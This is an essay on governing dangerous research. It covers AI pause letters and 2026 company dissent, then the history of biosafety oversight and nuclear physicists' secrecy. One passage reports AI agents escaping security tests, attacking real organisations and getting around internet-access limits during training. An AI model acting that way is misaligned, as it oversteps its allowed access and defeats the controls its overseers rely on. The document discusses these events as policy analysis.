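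The Future of Life Institute's March 2023 open letter was mostly about the pace of AI research. It asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's latest model, for at least six months so that developers and outside experts could agree on safety rules. It argued that developers were racing to build systems that nobody could understand, predict or reliably control. The letter also asked whether people should build minds that might replace them, and said that unelected technology leaders should not make that decision. These questions are about the research itself, and a six-month pause could not have answered them.

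More than 30,000 people signed the letter, including Elon Musk and several leading researchers. No major company announced a pause in response. Sam Altman said the letter lacked technical detail about where a pause was needed, and added that OpenAI was not then training GPT-5. Musk launched an AI company, xAI, later that year.

In October 2025 the same institute published a much shorter statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and controllably, and until the public strongly supports it. Unlike the 2023 letter, the statement set no date for work to resume. It also differs from nearly every other demand made of AI developers because it requires public support, which a company could lack even after proving that its system was perfectly safe.

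### Dissent inside the companies in 2026

In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies, including senior researchers at OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic, signed the letter *Pacing the Frontier*. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) reports that they called for tools to deliberately slow the pace of automated AI development, in which AI systems do much of the work of building their successors. They objected to the pace, and people can consistently do that while working on capabilities research, just as a driver can support a lower speed limit.

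Jacob Coxon, the pretraining researcher who resigned that September, was harsher. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote of OpenAI and Anthropic. He thought OpenAI's staff had not absorbed how much was at stake, while Anthropic's staff understood the risks but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they trusted no rival to be as responsible.

Coxon complained that the companies were racing towards AI that improves itself, and gambling with other people's lives to do it. A slower company with a convincing safety plan might satisfy his objection to the racing, but his objection to the gambling would remain for as long as the people whose lives were at stake had no say. His resignation letter did not stop any work, but it prompted two senior colleagues to confirm part of what he said.

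Evan Hubinger, whose risk estimate is quoted in the first section, was one of them. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team at Anthropic and was speaking for himself, wrote that more senior employees tend to be more worried. He said that companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors. He added that researchers have only "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior".

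Marks was explaining why the work goes on, which may or may not justify it. Commercial pressure causes companies to do many things, but the people exposed to the risk don't have to accept it as a good reason. Fear of a worse competitor is the race argument again, which is sometimes a good argument.

Nolan reports a different defence from executives at both companies, who argue that safety and capability do not really conflict. More powerful models seem to follow their users' intentions more reliably most of the time, but the consequences can be worse when they don't, and that harm could outweigh the gain in reliability.

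### The replies from the top

On 12 September, five days after Coxon's post, Amodei published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. According to the Indian news agency ANI, he proposed three steps: outside evaluators working inside the companies, coordination across the industry on the pace of progress, and cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else. Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" and promised that OpenAI would take the first step too, and Musk wrote that "Dario is right."

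Agreement among three competitors has some value because each can now quote the others' words back at them. But it is easy to endorse a slowdown that also binds your rivals, and the only firm commitment was to let outsiders inspect their work. Evaluators inside a company may discover that a model is dangerous or that its safeguards are weak. Amodei's second step would do more to change the pace of development, but no company can take it alone.

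Mark Zuckerberg was not persuaded. He implied that the industry as a whole did not need to slow down, and pointed out that Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety and security concerns, as ETV Bharat reported. So he accepted that a model can be too risky to release on schedule, but thought each company could decide for itself when to delay. That might work for a model that endangers mainly its own users, but it does not protect people whom a less careful company puts at risk.

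President Trump objected specifically to government limits. According to Axios, he said that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president. On 29 September he vowed never to "stifle" AI, the Associated Press reported. The same day, he and six technology companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls and outside auditors. He did not offer a reason for any particular piece of research, and in his view developers do not owe the state one.

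### What the pauses and safety cases ask for

By then OpenAI and Anthropic had both paused some of their work. The immediate cause was that their models had repeatedly broken out of security tests and attacked real organisations, including Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

For two weeks in August, OpenAI stopped some of the training that prepares its latest models for release, and it kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic stopped outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and suspended its riskier training exercises for several weeks, as it announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). When OpenAI's large run began, the company told reporters that the new model would be significantly more powerful than GPT-6 Astra, its most capable public model.

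In late September OpenAI paused again, this time ceasing to train and test its most capable models or run them with access to tools. The Press Trust of India linked the decision to an agent that had got around limits on its internet access during training, while the Associated Press linked it to agents that had probed US government websites over the summer. OpenAI said it would resume once it was confident it had additional safeguards.

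The companies lost time in a close race by pausing, so these pauses were more than gestures. But their purpose was narrow: in each case the company stopped because a system had escaped its limits. To start again, the company had to make sure the limits held, but nobody at OpenAI had to show that the next model was worth building.

In September, OpenAI called for safety cases before large training runs, which would make such checks routine. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a particular system is safe enough for a particular use. Engineers have long written them for nuclear plants and oil rigs. *Safety Cases* (Clymer et al., 2024) describes four kinds of argument for AI systems. A developer could argue that the system is unable to cause a catastrophe, that outside controls would prevent it from causing one, or that it would be trustworthy even if those controls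 failed. For systems too complex for people to judge, the developer may be able to rely on credible advice from other AI.

All four are harder to make before training, when there is no system to test. A developer would have to predict what the model will be able to do, and scaling laws predict general performance much better than hacking ability. The developer would also have to show that its controls will work during training, the stage at which at least one of OpenAI's agents got past OpenAI's controls. Still, the right time to ask for a safety case is before training. Safety cases written only before release would not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, because the models involved were still being tested.

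A safety case covers whether the developer can contain the danger, but not why the developer wants to create it. Regulators in other fields sometimes consider the two questions separately. In Britain, the operator of a new kind of nuclear reactor needs a safety case. The government must also decide that the practice is "justified", meaning that its benefits outweigh the harm that radiation may do to people's health, so even a very safe reactor would fail this test if it produced nothing useful.

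The two questions are hard to separate completely, because "safe enough" depends partly on what the system is for. Suppose a developer shows that a training run has a 1 in 10,000 chance of letting a dangerous model escape. A regulator might accept that risk for a system likely to cure a common cancer and reject it for one that writes better advertisements. Whoever sets the risk limit has to form some view of the benefits, even if the developer never has to state them.

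The rule also needs a definition of a large training run, and the simplest is based on the amount of computation. If the limit were 10²⁷ operations, a model that needed 1.5 × 10²⁷ would require a safety case. If the cheaper training method works by halving the computation, the same model would need 0.75 × 10²⁷, and its developer could train it without a safety case unless the regulator lowered the limit.

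## How did biology come to require a justification for dangerous experiments?

Biologists who want US government funding for certain experiments on germs must justify the work before they start, whereas NeurIPS asked AI researchers to describe possible harms after they had finished. Since July 2026, the government has refused to fund some experiments whatever the justification. These requirements developed over about fifty years. Scientists first asked one another for reasons, then university committees asked them, and later a government panel did.

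### A telephone call and a letter

In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to put genes from a monkey virus into a bacterium that commonly lives in the human gut. The virus could cause tumours in rodents. Robert Pollack, a cancer researcher, telephoned Berg to ask what would happen if the bacteria got out. Berg consulted other colleagues, found he couldn't rule out the danger, and put off the experiment.

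Over the next three years, recombinant DNA (DNA joined from different sources) became much easier to make. In July 1974 Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to defer two kinds of recombinant-DNA experiment until they understood the hazards better. They admitted that they were judging what might happen and had little evidence of actual danger. They couldn't punish anyone who ignored the request, but by most accounts everyone complied.

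About 150 people, most of them molecular biologists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California in February 1975 to decide how the work could resume. They agreed that experiments with a higher estimated risk would need more secure laboratories and weakened bacteria that could hardly survive outside them, and that scientists would continue to put off the most dangerous experiments. Lawyers at the meeting warned the scientists that they could be liable for accidents, which seems to have made rules more attractive to them.

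The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which pays for much of the world's biomedical research, turned these ideas into guidelines in 1976. A researcher had to satisfy a biosafety committee at her institution. The guidelines are a condition of NIH grants and apply to institutions it supports (NIH, 2026), so a company that took no NIH money could ignore them.

When Harvard planned a new laboratory for recombinant DNA in 1976, the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, obtained a halt to the riskier work and appointed a panel of residents to investigate. The panel listened to scientists on both sides for months, then recommended letting the research go ahead with some extra safeguards. This is one of the few cases in which researchers had to persuade a laboratory's neighbors.

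No disaster followed, and NIH began to relax its guidelines within a few years. James Watson, who co-discovered the structure of DNA, later regretted signing the 1974 letter. He had a point, since the feared hazards of most recombinant work turned out to be small. But Berg and his colleagues could not have known that in 1974, and the delay lasted less than two years for most laboratories.

### What Asilomar left out

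The organisers of Asilomar limited the meeting to accidents and deliberately kept biological weapons and the ethics of altering human genes off the agenda. Critics have complained ever since that the scientists chose the part of the problem they could solve with better laboratories, solved it, and so kept control of their own work.

The organisers could reply that they had four days, and that a meeting that also tried to settle the ethics of genetic engineering would probably have agreed on nothing. The narrow agenda produced rules that people followed. That is a good defence of the meeting, but it doesn't excuse the lack of a second one to take up the remaining questions.

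Weapons were the more serious omission. The Soviet Union had signed the treaty banning biological weapons in 1972 but was secretly expanding its weapons programme while the scientists met. Secure laboratories and weakened bacteria protect people from a careless researcher, but not from one who wants to cause harm or one who publishes a method that somebody else uses as a weapon.

### Seven experiments of concern

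American officials took deliberate misuse much more seriously after somebody posted letters containing anthrax in 2001, killing five people. In 2004 a committee of the US National Academies, chaired by the geneticist Gerald Fink, published *Biotechnology Research in an Age of Terrorism*. It listed seven kinds of experiment that should get extra scrutiny, whatever the researcher's intentions. They were experiments that would

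- show how to make a vaccine ineffective
- make a germ resistant to useful drugs
- make a germ more harmful
- make it spread more easily
- change which species it can infect
- help it escape detection
- help somebody turn it into a weapon.

Fink's committee wanted biosafety committees to review such experiments before they began, and it expected most of them to go ahead. It also wanted a national board to advise on difficult cases. In 2004 the government created one, the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which could give advice but couldn't stop an experiment. The board had up to 25 voting members from science, law enforcement, publishing and other fields.

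The board had an early test in 2005, when researchers reconstructed the influenza virus that had killed tens of millions of people in 1918. It supported publication, but by then the researchers had already made the virus.

The government was slow to act on the list. It did not require its own agencies to look for such experiments until March 2012, after two of the experiments had caused an international controversy.

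### The bird flu dispute

H5N1 is a type of bird flu that people rarely catch. By 2011, doctors had confirmed several hundred human cases, and more than half of the patients had died. The virus did not pass easily between people. That year, two groups reported producing versions that could spread through the air between ferrets, which researchers use because they catch flu much as people do. Ron Fouchier led one group, at Erasmus University Medical Center in Rotterdam, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka led the other, at the University of Wisconsin–Madison. NIH had helped pay for both projects.

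The researchers said the work would help the world prepare for a pandemic. Some virologists had doubted that H5N1 could ever spread this way among mammals, and a government that believed them might have stopped preparing for it. Health officials who knew which genetic changes to worry about could look for them in samples from birds, and vaccine developers could start work sooner. Defenders also pointed out that the altered viruses were less deadly to ferrets than the original.

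Critics doubted most of these benefits. Knowing which changes to look for helps only if people collect samples and analyse them quickly, and few of the countries where H5N1 was common could do so. A change that matters in one strain may not matter in another, and the virus might start spreading between people through changes that nobody had studied. The critics weighed these uncertain benefits against the chance that an accident would start a pandemic, or that somebody would copy the experiments to cause harm.

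The defenders have been partly vindicated, since public health laboratories now check new H5N1 samples for changes that these experiments identified. This shows that the results were useful, but not that they were worth the risk or that only this method could have produced them.

In December 2011 the advisory board recommended that the journals *Nature* and *Science* publish the main findings without the details that would let others repeat the work. It had never made such a request before. Scientists and health officials with a good reason to see the details were supposed to get them privately, but nobody had a system for deciding who qualified. In February 2012 a meeting at the World Health Organization, attended mostly by flu specialists, favoured full publication after a delay.

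The board changed its mind at the end of March. It unanimously supported publishing Kawaoka's revised paper in full, and supported publishing Fouchier's by 12 votes to 6. It had concluded that the revised papers would not immediately help anyone cause harm, and that the findings might improve the monitoring of wild viruses. Michael Osterholm, an epidemiologist on the board, complained to the government that it had designed the meeting to produce this result. Meanwhile the Dutch government told Fouchier that he needed an export licence to send his paper abroad. He applied under protest and got one. Both papers had appeared by the end of June.

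The board had decided only who could read about the experiments. Before Fouchier and Kawaoka did the work, nobody outside the funding agencies had asked them whether the benefits justified the risks.

In January 2012, Fouchier, Kawaoka and 37 colleagues also announced a voluntary 60-day halt to such experiments, which ended up lasting a year. Berg's group had called for the 1974 pause to find out whether the work was safe enough to do, but the flu researchers already thought theirs was worth doing and wanted time to explain its benefits and let governments discuss it.

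They also decided for themselves when to start again. As Yandell reports in *Regulating Dangerous Research*, the American government published two new sets of rules on 21 February 2013, the month after the halt ended. In May a Chinese group published experiments that combined H5N1 with a human flu virus. The group had done the experiments before the halt began, so it had broken no promise, but Robert May, a former president of the Royal Society, called the work "appallingly irresponsible".

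### A pause with money behind it

In 2014 American government laboratories had several accidents. One laboratory exposed staff to live anthrax, another sent out a flu sample contaminated with H5N1, and somebody found forgotten vials of smallpox in a storeroom. None of these accidents involved gain-of-function research, but they made it harder to believe that good laboratories don't make mistakes.

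That July, the Cambridge Working Group, made up of 18 scientists, demanded a halt to experiments that create potential pandemic pathogens until someone had objectively quantified the risks. More than 300 others later signed its statement. A rival group, Scientists for Science, replied with a statement that the work could be done safely and was necessary for medicine, which gathered more than 200 signatures. The virologist Ian Lipkin signed both statements.

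In September the government told universities to look for worrying projects themselves. According to Medical Xpress (2014), scientists would have to tell their employers about any project that raised concerns, and the employers would have to evaluate it and report to the government or risk losing federal money. The government had recently checked a few hundred projects on 15 dangerous pathogens and toxins, and only a handful met its criteria for special attention.

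In October the government went further and stopped new funding for experiments expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous or more transmissible in mammals. It asked researchers who already had grants to pause voluntarily. The pause affected 18 projects, and officials soon exempted seven of them. The first version of the rule seems to have covered a good deal of work that the government wanted to continue.

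### Benefits must justify risks

The pause lasted until December 2017, when the Department of Health and Human Services adopted a framework with eight criteria for deciding which of these experiments to fund. Independent experts had to find the research scientifically sound, and the pathogen had to be a credible source of a future pandemic. The possible benefits to society had to justify the risks. There could be no feasible and equally effective way to answer the same question with less risk. The researchers and their institution had to be able to work safely and respond to accidents, they had to plan to share the results responsibly, and the funding had to allow continuing oversight. Finally, the research had to be ethically justifiable.

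Klotz and Koblentz, members of an arms-control centre's scientific working group, thought the principles reasonable but the review process too weak.

The rule about safer methods was probably the most demanding, because it made the researcher compare her experiment with others she could have done. The result of that comparison depends heavily on how she words her question. If she asks whether a particular virus can become airborne in mammals, making an airborne version may be the only way to find out. If she asks how to prepare for bird flu, she can study weakened viruses, collect more samples from farms or develop vaccines that work against many strains. A panel that accepts her wording has therefore already accepted much of her argument for the experiment.

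Applying the rule about benefits and risks required numbers that nobody agreed on. In 2014 the epidemiologists Marc Lipsitch and Thomas Inglesby estimated that each year of such work in one laboratory carried a 0.01 to 0.1 per cent chance of starting a pandemic. They multiplied this by the number of people a pandemic might kill and got between 2,000 and 1.4 million expected deaths for each year of work. Fouchier replied that an escape from his own laboratory would start a pandemic less than once in 33 billion years. Even their lower estimate of the probability is more than three million times higher than his. Lipsitch and Inglesby had used accident rates at other laboratories, while Fouchier adjusted for every extra precaution at his own. His figure assumes that these precautions always work roughly as planned, which the accidents of 2014 gave people some reason to doubt.

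The department is known to have reviewed only three projects in the framework's first five years. It did not announce its decisions. The public learned from the journal *Science* in 2019 that reviewers had allowed Kawaoka's and Fouchier's laboratories to resume their work. This time the two men had to justify their experiments before starting, but only to officials who never published their reasons.

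### From review to prohibition

The Covid pandemic, whatever its origin, brought more pressure for tighter rules. According to Science's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024), critics were especially concerned about American-funded experiments on bat viruses in Wuhan. A new government policy in May 2024 required special reviews for more studies but was narrower than an earlier proposal. Supporters called the older rules "insufficient to ensure safety and security", according to the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health.

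Zimmer and Mueller (2024) reported in the New York Times that the 2024 policy directed any institution that took federal money for the life sciences to apply similar oversight to its privately funded work. The policy didn't directly regulate private research.

That policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, President Trump signed an executive order that suspended federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research and gave officials 120 days to replace the policy. The replacement, *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), took them more than 14 months. It is dated 20 July and was published on 28 July. In NIH's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), the agency's director presented it as the first explicit prohibition of such work.

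The policy covers research that seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving any of seven outcomes, if it could also seriously harm society. The virologist Wain-Hobson points out in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research* that most of these outcomes come from Fink's list, and that the ban would cover the H5N1 experiments and the revival of the 1918 virus. The table compares the policy with the 2017 framework.

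| | 2017 framework | 2026 policy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Research covered | Work expected to create an enhanced potential pandemic pathogen | Work with any biological agent that risks one of the seven outcomes and serious harm to society |
| What the researcher has to show | The benefits justify the risks, and no safer method would do | The work is not dangerous gain-of-function research |
| Who reviews it | A panel at the health department | One independent body for the whole government |
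| If the work is in the category | The government may fund it | The government may not fund it |

Before a virologist applies for a federal grant, she must now state in writing whether her project is in the banned category or might be. If it might be, she and a committee at her institution compare its risks and benefits. If the agency is interested, they write a fuller assessment and a plan to keep the work out of the banned category. The independent body then has about 90 days to make a recommendation. If her results later move the project towards the banned category, she must stop immediately and tell the agency within 24 hours. If she or her institution breaks the rules, both can lose federal life-science funding for up to five years.

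Under the 2017 framework, a researcher could argue that the benefits of a very dangerous experiment justified its risks. The new policy says that for some research the benefits clearly do not outweigh the risks, and that nobody should do it "in any circumstance". But a footnote to the definition of this category says that possible medical benefits should be weighed against possible harm to society. If reviewers use the footnote to decide what is in the category, the old argument about benefits will continue as an argument about which research the category covers.

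Parts of the new system were still unfinished late in 2026. One passage of the policy gives agencies 120 days to issue guidance and another gives them 180, so the deadline was either 17 November 2026 or 16 January 2027. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) explains that the 2025 suspension stays in force until the guidance and the review body are in place.

NIH also wants to replace the guidelines that came out of Asilomar. Its draft, announced in *Request for Comment* (2026), would extend biosafety rules from recombinant DNA to biological hazards in general, including natural germs that cause disease in people. In November 2026, NIH issued rules on ordering synthetic DNA, which somebody could use to build a dangerous virus. Starting in July 2027, researchers with federal funding must buy it only from suppliers that follow the national screening policy,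 according to Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*.

### Bacteria that nobody has built

The clearest recent case of scientists objecting to a whole line of research is their opposition to creating mirror bacteria, which do not exist. Many of the molecules in living things can take left-handed or right-handed forms, like a pair of gloves, and life uses almost entirely one form of each. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms. Immune systems recognise germs partly by the shape of their molecules, so they might not detect it, and the viruses and other predators that keep ordinary bacteria in check might not be able to attack it.

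In December 2024 a group of scientists warned in *Science* that a mirror bacterium could cause severe infections in people, animals and plants, and said nobody should make one. They published a 299-page technical report with the warning. According to The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it*, several of them had once regarded mirror organisms as a long-term goal but changed their minds after studying the evidence. They thought the ability to build one was "at least a decade away".

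This timing made restraint much easier than in the flu dispute. No laboratory had results waiting for publication, and few careers depended on finishing the work. The scientists could also give up the organism but keep working on mirror-image molecules, which may make long-lasting drugs and cannot reproduce. *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* (Ireland, 2026) quotes the synthetic biologist John Glass as saying that "pretty much everyone agrees" about the danger.

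Ireland adds that preventing mirror life is proving harder than it sounds. Banning only the finished bacterium would leave people free to make nearly all of its parts, while banning the parts would stop some medical research. A footnote in the American policy of July 2026 includes creating mirror organisms among the banned outcomes, but the policy does not specify how close to creating one a federally funded laboratory may come.

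### Too weak or too strict?

Some critics think these rules do too little. The rules mostly apply to people who want federal money, and the 2026 policy says that stopping all the research the policy calls dangerous would require Congress to act. Institutions that take federal life-science money must report such research even if someone else pays for it, but the policy only encourages other laboratories to follow its procedures. In mid-November, further rules for private research were still left for a working group to explore, according to Jones Day (2026).

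Researchers are also the first to judge whether the rules cover their own work. In 2022 a group at Boston University combined parts of two variants of the Covid virus. Critics said the experiment should have had an extra review, but the researchers denied that it was gain-of-function research, and NIH said it had not funded the work. Under the new policy, the review body can audit up to a quarter of the statements in which researchers say their work is not covered, to discourage convenient answers. That could be a real improvement if somebody pays for the audits.

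Governments have mostly acted after a scare. The anthrax letters, the ferret experiments, the accidents of 2014 and the pandemic each led to new rules within a few years, while the government took eight years to use Fink's list. Rules made this way tend to cover whatever went wrong last. But the 1974 letter and the warning about mirror bacteria came before any accident, and both came from people who might have done the work themselves.

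Critics on the other side say the rules hold back research that could save lives. The American Society for Microbiology said the 2026 policy would make it harder to respond to outbreaks, as reported in CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*. The society's chief strategy officer, Allen Segal, would rather spend money on safer laboratories and better training. In Reardon's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026), the immunologist Gigi Gronvall said she thought the policy was meant to "put a chill" on infectious disease research in general.

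The society represents people whose grants are at stake, but its worry is plausible. The policy replaces lists of particular germs with a judgement about what experts would expect with a "non-trivial likelihood", and getting that judgement wrong can lead to a five-year loss of funding. A cautious university may tell its researchers to avoid anything that might need a review. Nobody has counted the useful experiments that such caution prevents, and there is no way to count the accidents it prevents.

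Lipsitch, who has spent years asking for stricter rules, told Reardon that the policy could be anywhere from "too permissive to too restrictive". It could be both, because a vague rule with heavy penalties frightens careful researchers at universities that depend on federal grants, while reckless researchers with private funding can carry on as before.

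## What did nuclear physicists decide about their own research?

Nuclear physicists had to make decisions about their own research before biologists did, and with less help. In early 1939 no government had rules for uranium research, and few officials had heard of it. Over the next ten years physicists argued about what to publish, whether to build a weapon, how to test it and whether to build a far bigger one. Many of their letters, reports and petitions survive, so we know a good deal about their reasons.

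### Szilard tries to keep a secret

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled the Nazis, thought of a nuclear chain reaction in 1933. If one neutron could break up a nucleus and release two neutrons, those could break up two more nuclei, and so on. In uranium, 80 such doublings would split about 10²⁴ nuclei, or roughly half a kilogram, in about a millionth of a second.

As Weart recounts in *Scientists with a secret*, Szilard patented the idea of a nuclear chain reaction and persuaded the British government to keep the patent secret. In 1935 he proposed that physicists share dangerous results only with colleagues in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries. British physicists thought the reaction wouldn't work, and they were right about the versions he was considering then. They also found scientific secrecy alien.

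Szilard was in New York in January 1939 when he learned that scientists had split uranium. He asked Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, to keep further work quiet, and Fermi answered, "Nuts!" Szilard recalled that both men wanted to be cautious, but Fermi thought this meant playing down a remote possibility, while Szilard thought it meant assuming the worst and preparing for it.

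On 2 February Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot-Curie in Paris, who he guessed was working on the same problem. He warned of bombs that would be dangerous "particularly in the hands of certain governments", but he asked for nothing definite and promised to cable if American physicists agreed on any steps. No cable came for weeks, and in March Joliot-Curie's team published their finding that uranium releases neutrons when it splits.

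The Columbia physicists had found the same thing. Fermi thought publication was basic to scientific morality, but Szilard and Edward Teller outvoted him, and he asked the journal to hold the papers back. On 31 March their friend Victor Weisskopf cabled a plan to Paris. Physicists would still send papers to journals to establish who had discovered what first, but the journals would delay printing them. Laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts privately. Two prominent British physicists promised their support, and a competing group in Washington agreed to cooperate. Niels Bohr went along with the plan, although he doubted that anyone could make such a bomb or keep the secret.

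Joliot refused. In a letter that April he told Szilard that he agreed with the principle, but that newspapers had already explained what fission might lead to, and that an agreement would work only if it covered every laboratory able to do the research. He called these his only reasons, but his colleagues later remembered others. They doubted that everyone would keep to a pact promoted by two refugees, and they feared that if others published first, the French might lose the money they needed to develop nuclear power, which they expected much sooner than a bomb.

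Joliot's condition was reasonable, but his own group was the main one that had not yet agreed. On 22 April it published an estimate of three to four neutrons per fission (the true figure is about 2.5), which convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was a real possibility. Physicists in Britain and Germany alerted their governments, which began to support the research.

### The secrecy that held

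In spring 1940 Fermi and his student Herbert Anderson found that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, so a reactor could use it to slow neutrons down. Szilard asked them not to publish the figure. Fermi lost his temper, but George Pegram, who oversaw the Columbia work, sided with Szilard this time. German physicists measured the same quantity wrongly, gave up on carbon and turned to deuterium, a rare form of hydrogen, which they never had enough of. Weart thinks publishing the American figure might conceivably have changed the course of the war.

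Szilard also persuaded Louis Turner of Princeton to hold back a paper that predicted the element later named plutonium. In June two Berkeley physicists, who had not seen the connection with bombs, published the first step of the process Turner had described. Their paper drew protests from as far away as Britain and helped Gregory Breit, a Wisconsin physicist, win support for a formal system. Physicists would send papers on fission to his committee, which would circulate the sensitive ones privately and publish them later with the original date and an acknowledgement of the authors' public spirit. Within weeks, and without government involvement, the committee controlled what American physicists published on fission.

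Szilard had been making much the same argument since 1935, so the war was the main reason people changed their minds. Germany was defeating France as Breit wrote to the journals. Ernest Lawrence, the head of the Berkeley laboratory, told Breit that he would have opposed the plan six months earlier. But Breit also had two advantages over Szilard. He wrote as a member of a respected national committee, and his plan protected authors' claims to their discoveries. Szilard had seen the need for this too, and had suggested paying young physicists who gave up publications.

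The secrecy unintentionally alerted the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov to the American work. In 1942 he noticed that American papers on fission had stopped appearing, guessed why, and urged Stalin to start a bomb project. The secrecy did not slow the research in America, and Szilard did not want it to. He wanted to keep the results from Germany, and in 1939 he and Albert Einstein had already begun to press the American government to support the work.

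### Rotblat leaves the bomb project

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist working in England, saw in 1939 that a bomb might be possible and consulted his former supervisor in Poland, Ludwik Wertenstein. Secular Solstice's *Joseph Rotblat on the Development of Nuclear Weapons* quotes Rotblat's account of the conversation. Wertenstein could find no mistake in the calculations. He said he would never do such work himself but would not try to influence Rotblat, who had to follow his own conscience.

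Rotblat joined the Manhattan Project because he feared that Germany would build an atomic bomb. He wanted the Allies to have one only so that they could threaten to retaliate, as he explained in a 1985 essay quoted by Miller (2005) in *leaving manhatten project*. He never imagined that they would use it, even against Germany.

Over dinner at Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the bomb, Rotblat heard General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, say in March 1944 that its real purpose was to subdue the Soviets. He recalls this in *Rotblat Account*, an extract from the same essay. Thousands of Russians were dying every day in the war against Germany, and Rotblat felt that Groves was betraying an ally. According to *Joseph Rotblat*, a book about him, he stayed several more months because he could not be sure that the Germans wouldn't find a shortcut. When he learned late in 1944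 that they had abandoned their project, he asked to leave, and sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve.

Many of his colleagues had also joined because of Germany, and Rotblat asked some of them why they stayed, both before and after he left. Most often they said they were curious whether the calculations would prove right. They thought the debate about using the bomb should wait until after the test. Others expected the bomb to save American lives by ending the war with Japan. Some agreed that the project should have stopped but feared for their careers. Rotblat adds that all these scientists were a minority, and that most on the project had no moral scruples and were content to let others decide how to use their work.

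Rotblat was recalling this forty years later, and because he left, he may judge those who stayed too harshly. Saving lives in the war with Japan was also a serious reason to stay, even if it was not why people had started. But Oppenheimer, the director of Los Alamos, supports Rotblat's point about curiosity. He told the laboratory's scientists in November 1945 that they had done the job because it was "an organic necessity", and that a scientist believes it is good to find out how the world works.

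In *Retrospective*, Holdren calls Rotblat the only scientist who left the project on moral grounds. A few others had refused to join, including Lise Meitner, who had helped to explain fission. Rotblat's departure had no visible effect on the bomb, partly because the head of intelligence at Los Alamos insisted that he keep his reason secret. Rotblat agreed to say that he was worried about his wife, whom he had left in Poland, so his colleagues never heard his moral objection, which might have troubled them. He later wrote that he was not sure he would act differently in the same situation.

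### Could the test set fire to the air?

In 1942 Teller asked a small group of physicists in Berkeley whether an atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere. Air is mostly nitrogen, and if the explosion made nitrogen nuclei fuse, they would release energy that might make nearby nuclei fuse too. Hans Bethe, who later led the theoretical work at Los Alamos, told the story to Horgan in *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*. Oppenheimer was alarmed enough to report the idea to his superior, Arthur Compton. Bethe did the calculations and found the reaction "just incredibly unlikely". Emil Konopinski and others at Los Alamos later studied it in much more detail.

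The fire could spread only if newly heated air gained energy from fusion faster than it lost it as radiation. Konopinski and his colleagues had few measurements, so they assumed the worst wherever they were unsure. Losses still exceeded gains at every temperature. The margin was narrowest at extremely high temperatures, where losses were only about 1.6 times gains, but no bomb then under consideration could heat the air that much. They found that even with a bomb larger than 1,000 cubic metres, a further loss of energy would stop the reaction.

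Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes their conclusion that no self-propagating chain of reactions "is likely to be started". But in their last sentence, they called further work "highly desirable" because of "the complexity of the argument and the absence of satisfactory experimental foundations".

This report dates from 1946, after the first atomic bomb was exploded in the Trinity test of July 1945, though Häggström presents it as one the physicists had before the test. Its caveat is therefore not evidence that they went ahead despite a written warning. Bethe told Horgan that earlier calculations had settled the question and that the danger never crossed his mind at the test. Soon after the war he was more guarded, telling a Senate committee that igniting the air or the sea seemed "extremely unlikely", according to Time.

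There is only poor evidence that the physicists also agreed on how large a risk they would take. The popular story that they did comes from an article that the novelist Pearl Buck published in 1959, 14 years after the test, based on an interview with Compton. Horgan reports her figure as slightly less than one in three million, while Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World* gives it as less than three in a million, nine times as high. With about 2.3 billion people alive in 1945, the first figure would mean nearly 800 expected deaths and the second about 7,000. Bethe, who did the calculations, said Buck had "completely misunderstood" Compton and that there had been no chance at all.

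If Bethe is right, the physicists had ruled out destroying the world, rather than accepting a small risk of it. The remaining danger was that they had made a mistake. Bomb designers did make a serious one in 1954, when they overlooked a reaction in the lithium fuel of a hydrogen bomb called Castle Bravo. They expected about 6 megatons and got 15, and the fallout sickened Marshall Islanders and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. The physicists of 1945 deserve credit for taking Teller's question seriously and making pessimistic assumptions. But the project was secret, so only people inside it knew about the question or could check the answer.

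### The Franck Report and the petition

Scientists at the University of Chicago had finished most of their part of the project by 1945. Arms Control Wonk's *The Franck Report* (2011) suggests that this gave them more time and distance for second thoughts than their colleagues at Los Alamos had. In June a committee of seven, led by the Nobel laureate James Franck and including Szilard, wrote to the government about the bomb.

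In *The Franck Report*, Franck, Hughes and colleagues (1945) admitted that they had no special authority on politics. But they knew of a danger that the public was unaware of, and thought this obliged them to speak. They wrote that scientists could once disclaim responsibility for how people used their discoveries, but no longer could because the danger was now much greater.

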